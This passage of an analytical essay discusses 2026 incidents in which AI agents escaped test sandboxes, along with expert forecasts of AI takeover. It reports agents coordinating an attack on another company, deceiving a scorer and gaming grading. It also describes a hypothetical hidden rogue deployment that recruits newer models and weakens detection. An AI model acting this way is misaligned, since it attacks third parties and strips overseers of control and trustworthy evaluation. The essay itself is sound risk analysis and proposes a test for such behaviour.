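The July attack came two months after the report and partly confirmed that warning. Agents coordinated on a larger scale than in METR's earlier incidents, and they kept working for days without OpenAI realising what they were doing. OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so they weren't a rogue deployment in the strict sense. OpenAI shut them down fairly quickly once it understood the problem, which fits METR's view that agents couldn't withstand a determined response. The early July repair is a poor test of that view, because OpenAI was trying to get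 its evaluations running again.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, gave a more alarming reading in late August, writing for herself rather than METR. Compared with the reward hacks publicly known six months earlier, in which single agents cheated to get good scores, she felt that the July attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

Cotra had read the agents' transcripts herself and was describing a change in what they were inclined to do. She pointed to the number of agents involved, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their plans were and how far they went to deceive the scorer. She argued that another change that large could motivate agents to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. She thought they would probably be able to start one within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Such a deployment could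 recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, until it controlled the company's AI development.

She did not predict a takeover within six months, and "halfway" isn't a measured probability. She also extrapolates from a small number of publicly known cases, the worst of which happened without OpenAI's production safeguards. Her argument depends very little on zero-days. She named five things that had surprised her, and none was the discovery of a new flaw. If the same agents had gotten out through a path that was already open and then cooperated as they did, most of her argument would still hold.

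### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training AI from human feedback, made the most prominent numerical forecasts of the autumn. In September he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (quoted in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). He has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, but says he speaks as a private citizen.

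In November, a speaker opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high. He defined a takeover as AI systems being in charge and pursuing goals, with people no more able to stop them than an individual could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

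A week later, in an interview published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly more than 10 per cent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. In that case, he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year.

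These numbers are roughly consistent. A 50 per cent risk spread evenly over three years would be about 21 per cent a year, and Christiano thinks much of the risk falls after the first year. If all of the first year's risk comes from superintelligence, a one-third chance of superintelligence and a takeover risk of more than 10 per cent imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover in over three cases in ten. This figure is the hardest to check, because nobody has yet tried to control such a system.

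Christiano's evidence is mainly about the pace of progress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano also doubts that companies' risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice trouble and respond.

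The July attack mostly illustrates how a takeover might begin. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises Christiano's scenario as a much larger version of the attack, in which a swarm of internal agents gains effective control of its own company and copies itself elsewhere. Counting past escapes wouldn't confirm or refute this forecast, because it concerns models much more capable than any that have escaped so far.

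Ordinary security mistakes matter in Christiano's forecast because they could let a rival steal a laboratory's methods and continue the work if that laboratory slowed down for safety. A weak password could therefore make loss of control more likely even if no agent ever used it. Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms.

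### Is a narrow aim reassuring?

Others see the incidents as engineering failures by companies whose agents were only trying to finish a task. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says basic engineering practices could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. She thinks OpenAI benefits from suggesting that its models have autonomy or intent, because this makes them look powerful and shifts responsibility away from the company. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport is sceptical of talk about secret agent "civilizations" and argues that stories about superintelligent machines breaking free had primed commentators to react as they did.

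Khlaaf relies on established engineering practice, which is good evidence about how the attack could have been prevented but weaker evidence about future risk. An agent doesn't need intent in any deep sense to keep attacking a closed sandbox, and the model's *a* measures only how often it does so. Newport's point about commentators may explain some exaggerated reactions, but it isn't relevant to what the agents did.

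Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets, given that they had internet access and ran without classifiers. His remark implies that the agents have a high propensity to attack, even though it sounds dismissive. If people who know these systems well expect agents to attack strangers whenever nothing prevents it, forecasters should worry more about the next time an agent has nothing blocking it.

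The investigations of the incidents better support the view that the agents had narrow aims. AISI and Anthropic both concluded that their agents acted as they did to solve their assigned tasks. OpenAI called the July attack an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. An agent that aims only to finish a task has little reason to hold on to power afterwards, so one of the conditions for losing control would be missing.

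Christiano worries that even narrow aims could lead to a takeover. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he thinks training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A system whose only goal is a high score would still have a reason to control whoever assigns it. In July, agents attacked another company largely to learn how a scorer worked, which is a small example of the same incentive. But they were after one test result, and most of the attack had died down before anyone forced them out.

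The two views predict different behavior once an agent has nothing left to gain from its task. Developers could test this by giving agents a task they can finish and more access than they need, then recording whether they give up the extra access, ignore it or try to keep it. If an agent repeatedly hid its access after finishing, that would be much stronger evidence of a goal beyond the task than any of the 2026 incidents, whether the agent got that access through a forgotten setting or a zero-day.
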